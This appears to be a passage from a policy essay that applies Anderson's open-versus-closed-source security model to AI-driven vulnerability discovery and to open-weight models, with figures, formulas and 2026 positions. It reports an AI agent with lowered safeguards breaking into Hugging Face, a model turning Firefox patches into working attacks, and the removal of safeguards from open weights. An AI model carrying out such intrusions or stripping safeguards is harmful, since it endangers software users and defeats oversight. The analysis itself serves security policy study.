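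Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of flaws. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS* (2010), he analysed 400 million alerts recorded over two years by intrusion detection systems, which flag network traffic that looks like a known attack. The alerts came from 960 clients of a security company. Attempts to exploit open-source vulnerabilities came about three days sooner than attempts on closed-source ones, and spread to about 50% more targets.

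In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, posted to the Dailydave mailing list, dave (2010) objected that such conclusions needed much more analysis. An industry analyst LinuxInsider interviewed asked how many flaws in proprietary code people had found but never reported. Neither objection accounts for the three days, but the second limits what they can show, because the study covers only vulnerabilities that were already public.

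That is also why Ransbotham's result is compatible with Anderson's. Once everyone knows that a flaw exists, nobody has to search for it, and the source code helps an attacker work out how to use it. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham allows that many readers may make open-source software safer before release, but argues that the same access may make it less safe afterwards. The period between publication of a flaw and patching matters a great deal in practice. Anderson wrote in 2005 that most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities for which a patch already existed.

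### Cheap flaws in 2026

AI models have since made flaws much easier to find. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) collect the public figures in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the open-source browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then credited a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, with 271 of the bugs it dealt with in Firefox 150. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. By comparison, Schryen counted 167 published vulnerabilities in Firefox 2 over more than two years.

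Mythos Preview also found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, despite decades of audits. This fits the slow decline that Ozment and Schechter measured. Under Anderson's model, a sudden fall in the cost of testing should also reveal many flaws even in well-tested code, because each tenfold increase in testing uncovers about as many as the last.

Making flaws easier to find need not favour attackers or defenders if both benefit, but Anderson's result also requires defenders to repair each flaw as soon as they find it. Pesoli and colleagues, all of whom have ties to security companies, argue that repair is now the bottleneck. They divide the work of fixing a flaw into generating candidate reports, checking them, showing that the flaw matters, preparing a patch, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has made generating reports very easy, but reviewing and releasing patches still depends on the people who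 maintain the software.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws for $10,000, and 200 of them are genuine. If each report takes an hour to check and each genuine flaw takes eight hours to patch and release, labor at $100 an hour costs $260,000. Each fix then costs $1,350, including $50 for the model. Making the model free would hardly change the total, and a less accurate model would raise it because somebody has to check every false report.

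Pesoli and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in open source, where the number of reports can grow at machine speed while maintainers' time and funding do not. If open projects take longer than closed vendors to fix reported flaws, the delay no longer cancels out of Anderson's comparison, and openness favours the attacker. Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month show that an open project can keep up if it has the staff and systems to sort, test and release patches. As with Schryen's vendors, resources and policy may matter more than whether the source is open.

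Delays in fixing flaws are also more dangerous when attackers and defenders use similar tools. Ozment's rediscovery rate of one in 13 came from people who mostly searched by their own methods. Two people who point the same model at the same code seem more likely to find the same flaw, so an attacker may already know about a flaw whose report has been in a maintainer's queue for months.

After finding a flaw, attackers often have to combine it with others and make the result work reliably against a well-defended target. This is why one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working iPhone attack in 2024. Across all the software it tracked, Google counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch existed, a third of the number that Mythos Preview found in a single browser. Defenders can act on a report without building a working attack, so Pesoli and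 colleagues expect cheap discovery to help them, provided they can process the findings.

If a maintainer with too many reports to handle closed the source of an established project, secrecy would protect only new code, because attackers can keep copies of everything already published. OpenBSD's record suggests those copies would stay useful for years. After 7.5 years, most of its code was still the original, and most of the vulnerabilities people had found dated from that original code. The protection for new code would weaken if AI models learned to read object code almost as easily as source.

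Closing the source would bring one advantage that Anderson's formula leaves out. Rescorla pointed out that a closed vendor may be able to fix a flaw in a routine update without announcing it, whereas an open project's patch shows everyone what was wrong. But he also mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were already taking vendors' patches apart to find the flaws being fixed. A maintainer who closed the source would also lose reports from outsiders who read the code, which is a gain only if the burden of checking those reports outweighs the harm the reported flaws would do.

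## What carries over to open-weight AI models

By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's open letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open-source software has shown that transparency can be safer than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They add that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

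The comparison with open source treats two questions as one. A model has flaws of its own, which outsiders might find and help to fix. People can also use it to find flaws in other software. A web server raises only the question about its own flaws, because it is of little use for attacking anything else.

Anderson's result bears on both questions, but neither the signatories nor Anthropic, which answered them, mentions it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask much the same question about AI research but cite a 2004 model by the legal scholar Peter Swire rather than Anderson. None of these writers has applied Anderson's assumptions to AI models, so doing so is an inference from his work.

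### The model as the system with flaws

Anderson's argument carries over fairly well to flaws that harm whoever runs the model. Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to answer customers' emails, and a malicious email can make the model reveal other customers' records. The company is the defender, and it has the same reason to install a better version as the owner of a web server has to install a patch.

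Anderson's argument carries over badly to misuse, where the user is the attacker and the victim is somebody else. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's network will not install a new version that refuses to give it, and the developer cannot recall the old one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, includes among the things developers give up when they publish weights the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways around them, control who has access and withdraw the model.

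This breaks the assumption that defenders repair each flaw they find. For a copy that an attacker has, the t in k/t stops growing on the day of release. Later research on the model won't make that copy safer, although it might improve the next model.

Anderson's argument understates the attacker's advantage when applied to open-weight models, because his attacker has to search for a flaw that the developer missed, whereas anyone with the weights can alter the model to remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

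A closed model also departs from Anderson's ideal case. Its developer can test it with full access to the weights, while outsiders, including attackers, can only use the service. The difficulty factors therefore do not cancel, and the failure rate is k/(λt₁ + t₂), where t₁ is the developer's testing and t₂ is the outsiders'. Anderson's reply, that outsiders soon do far more testing than insiders, is weaker here because an AI developer can have its own models attack one another around the clock.

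Suppose λ is 5 and the developer and the outsiders do equal amounts of testing. Opening the model would triple the failure rate, from k/(6t₁) to k/(2t₁), even if every copy received every repair. To make up the difference, openness would have to attract extra outside testing equal to four times the developer's own. A developer that monitors its service has a further advantage, because it can learn from attackers' attempts, which a software vendor seldom sees.

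One reply from supporters of open weights is that openness attracts researchers, some of whom cannot work without the weights. AISI agrees, and gives the work of its own Model Transparency team as an example. Such research is a good reason to expect later models to be safer, but it does not make the copies that attackers already have any safer.

Another reply is that closed weights may not stay closed. The signatories point out that intruders can breach closed models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), expects model theft to become easier. As with leaked source code, outside researchers would gain nothing from the theft. But a theft might not make the model available to everyone, so the risk of theft weakens the case for secrecy without removing it.

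Closed models can also do harm while they are still closed. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The commercial models they tried first refused the material because it contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

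The attacking model's safeguards had been lowered, while the defenders' models still had theirs in place. The incident shows that a restriction meant for attackers can end up restricting defenders, which matters more when the model is a tool than when it is the target. Commey cautions that the incident does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the intrusion.

### The model as a tool for finding flaws

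If attackers and defenders both get a model that makes flaws in ordinary software easier to find, λ falls equally for both, and Anderson's result predicts no long-run change in security. The remaining dispute is about the transition and whether defenders will do the necessary work.

If a program with k = 10 has had 1,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs 100 hours on average to find a flaw in it. If a new model then makes every flaw ten times easier to find, and both sides get it on the same day, the attacker's average time drops to 10 hours. Defenders have to test with the model for 900 hours, equivalent to 9,000 hours without it, to bring that average back to 100.

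A head start would let defenders do that work before attackers get the model. It would raise effective testing from 1,000 to 10,000 hours and, by Anderson's formula, expose about 23 flaws (2.3k, with k = 10). If maintainers repair all 23, the failure rate falls by 90%, which exactly offsets the attackers' gain in speed. If they repair only one, the failure rate falls by about 4%.

| When attackers get the model | Average time for them to find a flaw |
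|---|---|
| No head start for defenders | 10 hours |
| Head start, 1 flaw in 23 repaired | 10.4 hours |
| Head start, all 23 repaired | 100 hours |

The middle row assumes that the repaired flaw is typical, so maintainers who start with the flaws that are easiest to trigger will do better. But a head start does little for a project with a long repair backlog, however good the model is at finding flaws.

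A fix also protects users only once they receive it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a later model from Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox is open source, so the fixes were already public. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers did not need to find the flaws themselves, so each fix made users less safe for a short time.

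### How long a head start lasts

The best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones, and the gap gives defenders some time to prepare. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its general capability index. In October it put the gap on cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures come from different measures, so they do not show that the gap widened.

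AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it used few of them and the networks had no active defenders.

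AISI also warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reported that Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest closed models. This early result suggests that Kimi K3 had not made a similar jump.

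The gap is an upper limit on most defenders' head start, since only those with access to the closed model can use it. They also have to finish their work in time. Commey models this as a race in which selected defenders must deploy their protections before attackers obtain a substitute for the model and before its public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that the defenders win is

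m/(m + s) · (1 − e^(−(m + s)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window would then succeed only 11% of the time, and a longer window would barely improve those odds. In Commey's main illustration, defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, so a six-month window, close to the current gap in cybersecurity, would succeed about 60% of the time. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the formula is more useful for showing what a developer would need to know than for predicting the outcome.

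### Who could get the capability anyway

The idea that a release matters only for what it adds predates the current dispute. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers could build their own version and that secrecy would not work.

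Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides were relying too heavily on the comparison. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch is easy to make, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals had already used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Some of these harms would not fit Anderson's model, because there is no set of separate flaws for defenders to find and fix.

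In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues extended the concern to whole models, arguing that the risks of releasing some highly capable ones might soon outweigh the benefits. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues replied in 2024 that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to write a scam email adds little risk if a search engine already finds good examples.

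Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but it can mislead when developers release models one after another. Each developer can argue that its release adds little risk because a competitor will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem and advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice is hard to follow when developers work in rival countries and no one can hold them all to the same decision.

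Commey divides marginal risk by the kind of person who gains access. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign model. In the main illustration, 61% of them would have a substitute within a year without a release, compared with 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, a release would add more to what defenders can do after a year than to what these attackers can do. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly the model's full capability as an addition to what they already have.

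Which effect is larger depends on numbers nobody has. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, keeping the model closed was best in 32% of cases, almost level with releasing it with safeguards. Removable safeguards did well in Commey's comparison because they deter casual misuse, even though a capable attacker can remove them.

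### The positions in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the open letter within days. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted the US to keep advanced chips from China, to act against companies that train models on the outputs of stronger ones on an industrial scale, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

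Anderson's argument gives some support to the last proposal. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for ordinary software, because later testing can't improve the copies attackers will use. Mishcon de Reya objected that a large company can bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's answer was to exempt less capable models, which makes the choice of threshold important.

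Amodei also rejected the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. If he is right, Anderson's equivalence fails because repair is slow, and giving both sides the same model would favour the attacker for a long time.

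Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had opposed a general ban in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April. He estimated that open-weight models take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and considered that delay a good balance between safety and openness. He feared that a country that stopped building open models would lose its influence over them. He also expected that most attackers couldn't afford to run the strongest models, and guessed that one on the scale of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day.

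Later prices make that barrier look lower. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. Both models are weaker than Mythos. Attackers who rent a model do not have to buy the hardware, but the company that runs it could notice them.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, was neutral. He doubted that open weights could last, but preferred to wait because he expected governments to impose restrictions after the first serious incident. He thought the damage from hacking before then would be bearable. He was less sure about biological attacks, which are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempted one. His argument for waiting therefore depends on a small disaster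 coming before a large one. By the time new rules arrived, people would already have copies of the weights, so the rules could stop further releases but not undo earlier ones.

Mishcon de Reya argued that keeping weights closed might give defenders more time without changing the long-term outcome, and that defenders should build systems that stay secure when attackers have the same tools. Anderson's result supports the same conclusion for software, but it implies that the extra time matters more than Mishcon de Reya suggested. If openness and secrecy lead to the same long-run balance between attackers and defenders, the transition is when secrecy can help, provided defenders use that time to make repairs.

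On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency blamed hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

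The agency did not say how many attacks used open-weight models, so we cannot tell from its report how much difference their release made. It did say that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using AI to exploit them faster and more cheaply. A defender who had left them unfixed would have gained little from a model that was better at finding new ones.
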